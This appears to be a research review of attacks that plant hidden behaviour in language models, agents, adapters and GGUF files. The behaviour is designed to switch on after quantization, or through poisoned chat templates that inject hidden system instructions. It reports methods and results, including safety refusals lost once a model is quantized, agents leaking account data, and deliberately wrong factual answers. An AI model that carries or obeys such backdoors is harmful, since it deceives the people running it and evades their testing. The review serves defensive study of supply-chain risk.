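The attack had no measurable effect where quantization had already ruined the model. The unattacked Q2_K copy of Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on all four ability tests, and so did the attacked copies. They all scored 100% for secure code, presumably because they wrote nothing the analyzer could flag. A high security score therefore means little unless the model can also write working programs.

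### Which frozen weights matter

Another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B tested how much freezing weights contributes. Without freezing, McDonald's appeared in 4.7% of the Q4_K_M copy's answers. Freezing the largest and smallest weights in each block raised this to 9.2%, freezing the blocks that set the superblock's units raised it to 50.1%, and doing both gave the full effect.

When the shared units were not frozen, random noise changed 98% of the rounded values, because even a slight change to a unit shifts every value that depends on it. The Q6_K attack relied less on freezing and reached 57.1% without it. Egashira and colleagues attribute this partly to Q6_K's lack of an offset, which makes the search simpler.

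The table for this experiment lists 78.1% for the full Q4_K_M attack, but the main results list 86.9%. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it and the truthfulness score beside it, 48.8%, both match the Q3_K_M row of the main results. Egashira and colleagues also report a largest gap of 86.3 points in the single-type brand tests, which fits a rise from 0.6% to 86.9%.

### One upload for nine file types

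An attacker who relies on an honest quantizer can't choose which file a user will download, so a single model that works for every type is more useful than five separate ones, but it is also harder to make. If one type rounds a weight up and another rounds it down, the two permitted ranges overlap only at the weight's current value, so the attacker can't change it. The nine file types are mixtures of five basic types, one for each bit width from 2 to 6. When Egashira and colleagues required every weight to satisfy all five, only 4.2% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B could still be changed.

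They therefore widened the ranges. A weight very close to its rounded value is probably near the middle of its true interval, so it can probably move a little in both directions. This rule is provably safe for zero-shot methods with evenly spaced values, but for k-quants it is only a good guess. The widest version freed 65.3% of the weights, but random noise within the ranges then changed up to 26.7% of the rounded values. The insecure-code attack still worked with that much disturbance, while the brand-name and refusal attacks failed and needed a milder version that freed 38.6% of the weights and changed at most 7.6% of the rounded values.

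The resulting models misbehaved under all nine types, though less evenly than the separate ones. The smallest gap in secure code was 55.6 points, for Q4_K_S, according to the table, but the accompanying text gives 53.2. Brand mentions ranged from 23.9% for Q3_K_S to 85.9% for Q5_K_S.

The refusal figures for Q3_K_S, Q3_K_L, Q4_K_S and Q5_K_S are less certain. They range from 21.1% to 31.7% in the main results, but from 1.0% to 1.5% in an appendix. The appendix rows have exactly the same MMLU and truthfulness scores as the model with the planted brand name, so they probably show that model's results by mistake.

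### Removing refusals from chat models

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether quantization could switch off a chat model's safety training. They gave four models 300 harmful instructions and counted the responses that scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. The percentages are:

| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
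| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

At full precision, both attacked Llama models looked safer than the originals, so a user comparing safety scores would have preferred them. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B raised its rate of harmful responses from 8.0% to 93.7%, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points.

Without an attack, Q4_K_M quantization barely changed refusal rates in Kadadekar's tests. AWQ and GPTQ, however, removed most refusals from some small models without any tampering. A large increase in harmful answers is therefore much stronger evidence of tampering in a Q4_K_M copy than in an AWQ or GPTQ copy.

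### Partial transfer to GPTQ and HQQ

To find out whether the same approach works outside GGUF, Egashira and colleagues attacked 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B made with GPTQ and with HQQ (half-quadratic quantization), an optimization-based method that needs no calibration text. The results, in percentages, depended heavily on the behavior:

| Method | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | Brand name, full precision | Brand name, quantized |
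|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 89.2 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 40.2 |
| HQQ | 88.4 | 13.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| GPTQ | 96.0 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

HQQ copies were almost as insecure as the GGUF copy, and the gap under GPTQ was still 53.4 points. Brand insertion hardly worked under HQQ or GPTQ.

The tests with widened ranges suggest why. Insecure code survived when noise could change a quarter of the rounded values, but brand insertion didn't. GPTQ probably changes many values, because its adjustments depend on the quantizer's calibration text, and the planted behavior has to survive those changes to reach the user. It isn't clear why insecure code is more robust. It may only require the model to stop taking a precaution, whereas naming a restaurant in unrelated answers requires it to do something specific.

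These experiments did not include AWQ or the i-quants.

### Outliers that erase other weights

Zhan and colleagues add a few very large weights, called outliers, that make the result of rounding easy to predict, so they don't have to predict a complicated search.

Suppose a 4-bit method rounds each weight to one of 15 evenly spaced values, from -7 to 7 times a step, and sets the step to a seventh of the block's largest weight. For the block (0.90, 0.20, -0.40), the step is about 0.13, and the weights round to 0.90, 0.26 and -0.39. If the attacker adds a weight of 18.00 to the block, the step becomes 2.57. Every weight smaller than 1.29 in magnitude then rounds to zero, including all three original weights.

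An attacker who knows which weights quantization will set to zero can, in principle, use them to make an otherwise harmful model behave well at full precision. Quantization then removes that correction. The outlier also gives the attacker far more freedom than before, because each small weight can take any value between -1.29 and 1.29 and still be set to zero. In the 2024 experiments, the large weights in Phi-2 had a milder effect of the same kind, widening the intervals of the weights around them.

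This approach depends less on the details of the quantization method. GPTQ's adjustments and AWQ's scaling factors may change a small weight, but it still rounds to zero if it stays well below half a step. The attacker doesn't need to know the calibration text as long as the outlier is large enough to dominate its block. *Widening the Gap* reports high success rates in three attack scenarios under several methods, including AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF i-quants. Some of these successes were in cases where earlier attacks had failed.

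Seo and colleagues independently tested the outlier attack on three combinations of model and behavior, including one with Qwen2.5-7B, and quantized each with LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. In the eight of nine cases where the attack succeeded, the planted behavior never appeared at full precision but appeared in an average of 68.17% of tests after quantization. Counting the failed case as zero would lower that average to about 61%. Average MMLU scores fell only from 64.5% to 63.4%. Existing repairs left most of the planted behavior in place.

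However, all three methods in that test are zero-shot. The results support the idea that outliers can carry a hidden behavior, but they don't independently confirm that it survives GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF quantization. Li and colleagues provide some separate evidence for GPTQ and AWQ. Their malicious adapters became active when mounted on models quantized with either method. Because the attack leaves the model's own weights untouched, it shows that these methods can trigger a hidden behavior but provides little evidence of how well one survives inside the weights.

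### How practical the attacks are

The evidence is strongest for k-quants, with detailed results for three models, nine file types and three behaviors, plus the refusal tests. But it comes mainly from one group of researchers. Egashira, Staab, Vero and Vechev worked on both *Mind the Gap* and *Widening the Gap*, and the tests by Seo and colleagues did not cover k-quants.

The biggest difference between the experiments and ordinary practice is the importance matrix, or imatrix. *Mind the Gap* calculates the importance of each weight from the weights alone. Many popular publishers supply an imatrix, which changes the importance values and so can change the scales that the search selects. The attacker doesn't know which text the quantizer will use to make it. An imatrix would probably remove some of the planted behavior, and it might weaken brand insertion more than insecure code, as GPTQ did.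 Quantizers shouldn't count on it as a defense, though, because i-quants also depend on calibration text and the outlier attack works on them.

Custom mixtures of types are less of an obstacle. Liu and Tsai found that publishers' Q4_K_M files don't always follow llama.cpp's standard choice of type for each group of weights, which could weaken an attack prepared for the standard mixture. But the attack on all types at once prepares every layer for each of the five basic k-quant types, so it should work on most combinations of them.

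Anyone who can already fine-tune a model probably has enough computing power for the attack. Calculating the permitted ranges for Qwen2.5-3B took about a minute on one data-center graphics card. The largest model in *Mind the Gap* had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the attack works on the much larger models that many people run in quantized form.

An honest quantizer might also catch the problem before uploading. If the Q4_K_M copy mentions McDonald's in 87% of its answers, a few ordinary questions would almost certainly reveal it. The quantizer would notice the loss of refusals only by trying harmful requests, which is not a normal part of checking a conversion. Insecure code, the behavior that survived best across k-quants, HQQ and GPTQ, would be the hardest to spot.

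## Later attacks on chat models, translators, agents and adapters

The 2024 experiments planted insecure code, advertising and needless refusals. Other researchers have since used the same staged method to make chat models lose their safety training, translation models confuse friend and enemy, and software agents call the wrong tools. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) applies the idea to pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights instead of rounding them. The most recent attack hides the behavior in an adapter, a small add-on, without changing the model itself.

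Most of this work again uses zero-shot methods such as LLM.int8() and NF4, so it is weaker evidence about GGUF files than *Mind the Gap* is.

### Safety training that fails only after quantization

In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), Dong, Li and Guo attacked three chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The largest was Llama 2 7B. The paper assumes the same kind of attacker as the 2024 study.

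Before the attack, the models complied with at most 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Afterwards they complied with 0 to 6% at full precision and 90 to 97% once quantized. Dong and colleagues also ran PAIR, an automated search for prompts that get around safety training, against the attacked Llama 2 at full precision. It failed on all 50 requests they tried, so even someone deliberately trying to break the release with PAIR would have found nothing. The quantized copies still complied at least 95% of the time when given a safety prompt with example answers.

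Many users fine-tune a model before they quantize it. This should break the attack, because the extra training moves weights out of their preserving intervals, and it mostly did break the 2024 method. After Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an attacked 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the quantized copy's compliance fell from 94% to 29%.

To make the attack last longer, they measured how much harmful and ordinary training each change every weight, then confined the attack to weights that harmful training changes far more. A user's fine-tuning should mostly leave those unchanged. With this version, Q-Misalign, the InternLM2 copy still complied with 65% of harmful requests after the Alpaca training and 41% after training on another instruction set, Dolly. For a Gemma model, the figures were 53% and 56%, compared with 13% and 15% for the 2024 method.

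The effect wears off with further training. In a longer test on InternLM2, compliance was 78% after one pass through Alpaca, 24% after two and 11% after five. The unattacked model complied with 7%, so five passes removed nearly all of the planted behavior. Dong and colleagues also say that their attack can prepare a model for only one quantization method at a time, so the attacker has to guess which one the user will choose.

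### Training against the opposite answer

Song and colleagues removed that restriction for harmful requests by using the overlap of the intervals for LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4. Their main contribution is a different training objective. Earlier attacks only trained the model toward the answer the attacker wanted. But an answer that mentions McDonald's and one that doesn't may share most of their words, so training on the first can also make the second more likely.

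Song and colleagues instead train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one harmful and one benign. Leaving out some weighting factors, the harmful stage minimizes:

max(0, *L*<sub>harmful</sub> − *L*<sub>benign</sub> + *m*) + λ · *L*<sub>harmful</sub>²

Each *L* measures how improbable that answer is under the model. The first term reaches zero only when the harmful answer is more probable than the benign one by the margin *m*. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the harmful answer probable in its own right. The attacker swaps the two answers in the formula when retraining the full-precision model to behave well.

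The table gives attack success rates after quantization as percentage ranges across the three methods. "2024" is the attack method of Egashira and colleagues, as Song and colleagues ran it, and "new" is the contrastive attack method.

| Model | Brand name: 2024 | Brand name: new | Needless refusal: 2024 | Needless refusal: new | Harmful requests: 2024 | Harmful requests: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
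| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19–27 | 84–92 | 27–39 | 74–86 | 89–94 | 97–98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27–28 | 65–78 | 35–41 | 68–73 | 87–91 | 91–96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21–35 | 80–83 | 24–41 | 66–70 | 71–78 | 86–93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23–25 | 69–76 | 18–25 | 63–73 | 82–89 | 94–96 |

At full precision, the new attack's brand name never appeared, and neither of the other behaviors exceeded 4.4%.

The 2024 method's low scores for advertising and refusals match Seo and colleagues' findings on newer chat models. The new results show that such models are not inherently resistant and that the older training was a poor way to plant those two behaviors.

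Nearly all of the gain comes from the harmful stage. On Llama 3.2 1B, the brand name appeared in 27 to 45% of answers when that stage used only the second term, and in 76 to 83% when it used both. Changing the objective for the retraining made little difference, as one would expect of a stage that doesn't alter the quantized copy. Song and colleagues' version of Q-Misalign, which changes only the retraining, likewise did about as well as the 2024 method. (They had to rebuild it from the paper, because Dong and colleagues had not released their code.)

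The attack on safety training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score for truthful answers under LLM.int8() from 56.4% to 37.7%, while its MMLU score stayed at about 65%. The 2024 method caused a similar drop. The figures for harmful requests may be somewhat high, because Song and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which would include nonsense. They tested no model above 3 billion parameters and left GGUF as an open question.

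### Translators that swap friend and enemy

The earlier attacks targeted models that generate text by continuing a prompt. Dardini and colleagues attacked two translation models from Meta, NLLB-200 and M2M100, each with a little over a billion parameters. These models use one part of the network to process the whole source sentence and another to generate the translation. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model for translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, and users quantize it to run on small devices in the field.

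In the harmful stage, the models learned to swap the Ukrainian words for "enemy" and "ally". A report of an enemy at some map position then becomes a fluent report of an ally there. The table shows the share of friend-or-foe terms that the models swapped, and their BLEU scores, which measure how closely translations match reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Version | Terms inverted (%) | BLEU |
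|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full precision | 0.00 | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | LLM.int8() | 55.96 | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | NF4 | 82.27 | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | Full precision | 0.00 | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | LLM.int8() | 83.32 | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | NF4 | 85.02 | 31.30 |

BLEU fell by 2 to 6 points after quantization. The results include no unattacked quantized copies, so it is unclear how much of that loss the attack caused.

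A language model wrote the test messages from military templates, and the same procedure produced the training data. Dardini and colleagues warn that such regular wording may make the swap easier to learn than it would be in real radio traffic. They also ran each experiment only once.

### A shift in political framing

The same researchers attacked two general models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They trained the models on right-leaning political answers, then retrained them on left-leaning ones while keeping the weights within the preserving intervals. A separate classifier scored the models' summaries of political texts on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. Quantization moved Llama's average score to the right by 0.29 under LLM.int8() and 0.33 under NF4, and Gemma's by 0.22 and 0.24.

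These numbers measure the distance between the two versions of each model, not whether the full-precision version was neutral. That version had been retrained on left-leaning text and may well have leaned left, so part of the shift could be a return toward the center. Even so, a user would find a shift in framing hard to notice, because no single summary needs to contain a false statement.

### When the user picks a different method

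Dardini and colleagues contrast an outsider, who has to guess the user's quantization method, with an insider, such as someone working for a supplier, who knows it in advance. To measure how much a wrong guess weakens the outsider's attack, they prepared models for LLM.int8() alone and then quantized them with other methods.

NLLB inverted 84.0% of terms under LLM.int8(), 46.3% under NF4, and 5.1% under both FP4 and plain 4-bit rounding. The last three methods all use 4 bits, so the number of bits can't explain the difference among them. The result depends on where each method's rounding boundaries fall relative to the weights the attacker has adjusted.

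The model family mattered too. M2M100's inversion rate fell from 86.4% under LLM.int8() to between 5% and 7% under every 4-bit method. But its NF4 copy scored 8.6 BLEU on a neutral translation test, compared with 35.4 for NLLB's. It had probably lost much of its ability to translate, so its low inversion rate may partly reflect general damage. The political slant disappeared in both models under NF4 and almost disappeared under the other 4-bit methods.

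These figures are uncertain because they come from single runs. NLLB's inversion rate under LLM.int8() is 56.0% in the main results and 84.0% in this test, and Dardini and colleagues don't explain the gap. A small change to the attack, leaving some of NLLB's weights out of the retraining, raised its inversion rate under NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8%, but a similar change had little effect on M2M100's.

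Choosing an unexpected quantization method therefore gives users some protection if the attacker prepared the model for only one method, but much less if the attacker prepared it for several.

### Why the older attack breaks an agent

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. The model writes the tool's name and the values to pass to it, and other software carries out the call. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) argue that a hidden behavior is more dangerous in tool calls than in ordinary text, because the action may happen before anyone reads the output.

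They began by applying the 2024 method unchanged to Qwen3.5-4B. The attacker binds a phrase in the input to an unwanted tool call, which the model is meant to make only when it is quantized and the phrase is present. The planted behavior never appeared at full precision and appeared in 93 to 100% of tests after quantization, but the quantized model had become useless as an agent. When an ordinary request needed one tool call, it made about five on average, and it made too many 70% of the time. The software would reject much of this output, and anyone trying the model would notice something was wrong.

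Liu and Yan trace the damage to the harmful stage. A model's ability to write well-formed tool calls depends heavily on a narrow range of layers, and the 2024 method retrains all of them. An attacker can't repair this in the second stage, which deliberately leaves the quantized copy unchanged. When Liu and Yan used that stage to train the model to imitate the original's tool calls, the quantized copy did no better.

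Their own version, AgentQ, makes smaller changes during the harmful stage and none in the last third of the layers. The quantized Qwen3.5-4B then averaged 1.8 calls where one was needed, which is much less conspicuous.

Liu and Yan tested AgentQ on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three behaviors: calling a tool of the attacker's choice, adding a marker to an otherwise correct call, and recommending a particular travel company. None of the behaviors appeared at full precision. After quantization, success rates ranged from 76% to 100%, but Liu and Yan list only the quantization method that worked best in each case (NF4, FP4 or 8-bit), so the rate for a typical user could be lower.

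AgentQ also reached 87% with AWQ but 0% with GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately, so the attacker's intervals mostly remain valid, whereas GPTQ adjusts weights during rounding, which invalidates the intervals. The outlier attack in *Widening the Gap* works despite these adjustments.

### What a trigger phrase adds

A trigger phrase is meant to hide the behavior from anyone who tests the quantized copy on ordinary requests. In the main AgentQ tests, the models never called the attacker's tool without the phrase. Moving or rephrasing the trigger lowered the success rate by no more than about 15 percentage points.

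An attacker can put the phrase on a web page or in a document that the agent reads, so it doesn't have to come from the user. When Liu and Yan placed it in a tool's output, the quantized Qwen3.5-9B made the unwanted call in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 when the output was clean. In a simulated banking task, an agent copied private account data into an outgoing transaction in 20 of 20 runs for each item tested.

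In return, the attacker has to predict more. The user's agent must have access to the tool the attacker chose and must receive the phrase. Liu and Yan suggest choosing common tools, such as those that send diagnostic logs.

The researchers' own case study casts doubt on how well the trigger kept the behavior hidden. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model three harmless tools and the diagnostic tool that the attack targeted, then asked it to calculate an investment return. Although no trigger phrase was present, the NF4 copy called the correct tool and then called the diagnostic tool nine times. It did this in all ten runs, while the full-precision model never did.

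Liu and Yan explain that their earlier trigger-free tests left the diagnostic tool off the list, so the model could not misuse it. But the case study also included a web search with clean results, and the NF4 copy misfired in all ten of those runs too. They don't reconcile this with the 30 clean runs without a misfire. A user who tried the quantized agent with a realistic set of tools might well have noticed the misbehavior by accident.

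### An adapter that reacts to honest rounding

Li and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who controls neither the model nor its quantization. The user quantizes a trusted base model with a standard method, then adds a malicious adapter downloaded from a hub. Adapters are a normal way to specialize a model. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and people often install them after at most a quick check.

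The attack doesn't use preserving intervals. If *W* stands for a layer's weights, *D* for the adapter's and *x* for the input, the layer computes:

at full precision: *Wx* + *Dx*

after quantization: *Q*(*W*)*x* + *Dx*

The adapter is identical whether or not the base model is quantized, so the outputs differ by (*Q*(*W*) − *W*)*x*, the effect of the rounding errors. Because the base model is public, the attacker can quantize it and find these errors in advance. Li and colleagues train the adapter with both versions of the base. For a chosen class of inputs, it learns to give the correct answer on the full-precision base and the attacker's answer on the quantized one. For all other inputs, it learns to answer correctly on both.

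They attacked three adapters that make decisions for other software. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Planted error | Base model | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods | GGUF Q4_K_M | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content labeled safe | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 47.7–94.0 | – | 12.2 |
| Negative financial news labeled neutral | Mistral 7B | 1.3 | 94.3–100 | 44.0 | 15.7 |
| Wrong function called | Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 88.0–97.6 | 55.2 | 12.1 |

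The attacker had trained for all five 4-bit methods (NF4, FP4, plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ). The 7.3% error rate at full precision does not indicate an attack, because the benign moderation adapter made the same error equally often.

The last two columns show quantization methods the attacker had not prepared for. The attack worked about half the time under Q4_K_M, though Li and colleagues didn't test all three adapters with that method. It was weak under LLM.int8(), probably because 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller and so do less to trigger the adapter.

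Changing the quantizer's calibration text also lowered the success rate for function calls. With GPTQ, the rate fell from 96.8% to between 33% and 66%, but with AWQ it fell only from 92.8% to between 86% and 90%.

Some users merge an adapter into the base model and quantize the result, which rounds the adapter's contribution along with everything else. Merging and then quantizing weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. The average success rate across the five quantization methods fell from 75% to 54% for moderation, from 99% to 43% for financial news and from 94% to 63% for function calls. For function calls, the rate after merging ranged from 1.6% with AWQ to 98.4% with plain rounding.

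All three adapters choose from a limited set of answers, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the experiments don't show whether an adapter could hide a more open-ended behavior, such as writing insecure code. Each adapter also has to match a particular base model, since it relies on that model's rounding errors.

### What an anonymous uploader could do

The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker supplies and what they have to predict about the user:

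| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A chat model | The user's quantization method |
| Song and colleagues | A chat model | That the user will choose one of three zero-shot methods |
| Dardini and colleagues | A translation or text model | The user's quantization method |
| Liu and Yan | An agent model, and usually a trigger phrase | One of the same three methods, and a tool the agent can use |
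| Li and colleagues | An adapter | The base model, and that the user will quantize it to about 4 bits |

Agnihotri and colleagues tried an attack that requires no upload. They took a model nobody had tampered with and searched for a 20-token string that, when added to a harmful request, would make the 4-bit copy comply while the 16-bit version refused. The effect was modest, with compliance rising from 44.1% to 46.2% in the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B and falling from 35.9% to 32.6% in the 16-bit version. The attacker also has to control the text of the request, so this method lets someone misuse a model but not harm the person running it.

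An anonymous uploader with a hub account could carry out any of the five attacks in the table. All start from public models, and none requires a stolen password, access to the user's computer or changes to the quantization software. Computing power is not much of a barrier either. Song and colleagues ran both stages of their attack on a 1-billion-parameter model in about seven minutes, using eight data-center graphics cards, which anyone can rent.

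The uploader's main difficulty is getting people to use the file. A chat model from an unknown account has thousands of competitors, although a specialized translator or agent has fewer. People may be more willing to use an adapter because they can get the base model from its developer and feel safe. AgentQ's planted tool calls are the hardest for an outsider to exploit, because the outsider has to guess the user's tools and usually also get a phrase into the agent's input. An insider at a software supplier would know both the tools and the quantization method.

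People who download ready-made GGUF files are less exposed to these attacks. Dong, Song, Dardini and their colleagues tested only zero-shot quantization methods, and AgentQ also covers AWQ. The adapter attack works only if the user installs a separate adapter or someone merges one into the model before quantizing it. An uploader who wanted to reach GGUF users through an honest quantizer would do better with the attacks built for k-quants and i-quants.

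## Tampering by the publisher of a quantized copy

Tampering is easier for a dishonest quantizer than for an attacker who relies on an honest one. Attacks on source models need a second round of training only to make the full-precision release look harmless. A quantizer who starts from a developer's sound release and publishes only the altered copy can skip that round. People who test the developer's release will find nothing wrong, because it never contained the harmful weights.

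A publisher who retrains the model changes its weights in ways that rounding alone would not, so someone who compares the copy with its source might notice. The publisher can make detection less likely by controlling how each weight rounds, or can leave the weights alone and edit other parts of the file. Editing those parts is much easier, and attackers have already done it.

### Choosing which way each weight rounds

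A weight that falls between two allowed values can round up or down. Plain rounding picks the nearer value for each weight separately, but this isn't always best for the model. In the first rounding example, the allowed values were -0.90, -0.30, 0.30 and 0.90. Suppose the same block contains two weights of 0.10, and ordinary text sends each an input of 1. The original weights give a sum of 0.20. Plain rounding changes both weights to 0.30, which gives a sum of 0.60. If the quantizer rounds the second weight down to -0.30 instead, the sum is 0, which is closer to the original.

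Rounding the second weight down also changes the output for inputs of 1 and -1 from 0 to 0.60, whereas plain rounding leaves it at 0. If a trigger produces such inputs, the quantized model responds to it in a way the original does not, even though it handles ordinary text slightly better.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces QuRA, an attack that uses this freedom. QuRA first generates a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, that already pushes the full-precision model slightly toward the attacker's chosen category. Then, layer by layer, it estimates which rounding direction for each weight would strengthen the trigger and which would preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the two directions match, it rounds the weight that way. If they conflict, it favors the trigger only for the small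 share of weights that strengthen it most and reduce accuracy least. It rounds the remaining weights so that the layer's outputs on ordinary inputs stay close to the originals.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. "Plain" is the accuracy of an honestly quantized model, and "attacked" is the QuRA copy's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

| Model and task | Plain, 4-bit | Attacked, 4-bit | Trigger success, 4-bit | Plain, 8-bit | Attacked, 8-bit | Trigger success, 8-bit |
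|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pictures (CIFAR10) | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 35.1 |
| VGG-16, pictures (CIFAR10) | 90.3 | 89.7 | 99.9 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 61.3 |
| ViT, pictures (CIFAR10) | 96.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| BERT, short film reviews (SST-2) | 85.3 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 99.2 |
| BERT, long film reviews (IMDb) | 90.8 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 90.3 | 63.3 | 70.6 |

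In the full-precision models, the same triggers worked on only 2 to 15% of inputs. The attack is weaker at 8 bits because rounding in the wrong direction moves a weight much less. Forcing the attack can ruin the model, as happened with the long film reviews. At 4 bits, ViT was more accurate after the attack than after plain quantization, probably because QuRA also optimizes the rounding of weights it does not need for the trigger.

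The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. On ResNet-18, the success rate was 3.3% with a fixed patch instead of a generated one of the same size. More calibration data also raised the rate, which Chen and colleagues measured at 21.9% with 64 pictures and 87.8% with 512.

Their imagined attacker hides malicious code in a quantization tool or an online conversion service and never sees the user's model or calibration data. A dishonest quantizer, by contrast, has both and can run any code, so the assumptions are stricter than this case requires.

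However, the study tested only small models that sort inputs into categories. The only language model was BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The study did not test a chat model or any GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ file. The GGUF format would not prevent this tampering, because llama.cpp multiplies each stored code by its scale without checking that the code was the nearest one to the original weight. It has not been shown whether rounding alone can make a chat model write insecure code or drop its refusals, which probably takes more than switching one label.

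### What a chosen imatrix or calibration text could do

A publisher could also run the standard tools unmodified and tamper with the model only through the choice of calibration data. This choice would be hard to object to, since publishers are free to use any text they like.

For k-quants, an importance matrix gives an attacker little control over how weights are rounded. It influences each block's scale and offset, but llama.cpp still rounds every weight to the nearest value that the scale and offset allow. There are more than four billion ways to round the 32 weights in a block up or down, and the attacker can reach only those that some scale and offset produce. Weights that share an input also share an importance score, so the attacker can't adjust each block separately. These limits apply even if the attacker makes up the scores instead of measuring them.

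GPTQ gives the calibration text more influence because it uses the text to adjust the weights. Changing the text greatly weakened the adapter attack by Li and colleagues, so a publisher who wanted a hidden behavior to survive could presumably search for text with the opposite effect. Even without tampering, GPTQ copies of small models sometimes lose most of their refusals. A publisher could therefore also make many copies with different texts and release the one that refuses the fewest harmful requests, and that copy would still be an exact product of its stated inputs.

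No experiment described here has planted a trigger through the choice of data alone. Chen and colleagues also changed the rounding code. The demonstrated effects of data choice are broader changes in quality. For example, an importance matrix made a useless 2-bit coding model work.

### The parts of a GGUF file that are not weights

Düzgün (2026) explains the layout of a GGUF file in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, written for the security project Malspark. The file opens with a short header that identifies the format and gives the number of metadata entries and tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). The metadata comes next, including the tokenizer and chat template. A table then lists each tensor's name, shape, type and position. After some padding, the weights fill the rest of the file.

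Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the header and table point to. Anyone can therefore add data after the last tensor without triggering a warning or affecting how the model loads or answers. Safetensors, a common format for full-precision releases, does not allow this, because its loader rejects a file unless the declared tensors fill it exactly.

Data after the last tensor does nothing by itself. The chat template is more dangerous because the inference software runs it at every turn. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* reports that nearly all GGUF models include a chat template.

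### How a poisoned template works

An honest template puts the conversation into the layout the model expects. A poisoned one does the same, but first checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If *T*(*m*) is the text an honest template would produce from the conversation *m*, the model receives:

with the trigger: hidden instruction + *T*(*m*)

without it: *T*(*m*)

The template presents the hidden instruction as a system message, which an application's developer normally uses to tell the model how to behave. Chat models are trained to give such messages priority, and the model cannot distinguish this one from a message the developer wrote. The user sees only their own question and the answer. When the trigger is absent, the template gives the model exactly the same text as the original template would, so casual testing does not reveal the tampering.

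Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, demonstrated such tampering for Pillar Security on a copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The copy told jokes and answered general questions normally, but added a malicious script when someone asked for a web page. Phi-4-mini needs a special template for calling tools, so an unusual template would not have looked suspicious.

Fogel also found that a careful user could check the wrong template, because Hugging Face's page displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could keep that file clean and put a poisoned template in the Q4_K_M file that most people download.

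### Results on 18 models

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the attack on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model with the clean and the poisoned template, both with and without the trigger phrase, so they could separate the template's effect from the phrase's.

In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", a phrase a user might well type unprompted. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the phrase was used with the poisoned template, but neither made much difference alone. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the clean template correctly answered a priest, but with the poisoned template it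 answered a doctor.

Larger Llama models were more vulnerable. With the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter version answered 19.2% of questions correctly, compared with 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, though they don't claim to have shown a causal link. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant, answering 67.6% correctly.

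In another test, models were instructed to slip the attacker's web address into their answers. On average, they did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when they had to encode it. No model did so without both the trigger and the poisoned template.

Switching to different software doesn't prevent the attack. Fogel and colleagues ran three of the models in four serving programs, llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates in the last three differed from those in llama.cpp by less than five percentage points on average, as expected when all four run the same template.

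### Poisoned templates in agents

The same file can do more harm in an agent, which acts on the model's output. Fogel and colleagues tried three models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks. With the trigger present, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's instruction in 68.9% of runs, Mistral-8B in 60.9% and Qwen3-8B in 19.2%. Without it, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the runs where the attack on Qwen3-8B failed, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while still reasoning, rather than recognizing the attack.

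On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B used the attacker's tool in 83.0% of triggered runs. GPT-OSS-20B used it in 33.5%, but it also chose that tool 17.2% of the time with a clean template, so the tampered template accounts for only about half of the 33.5%.

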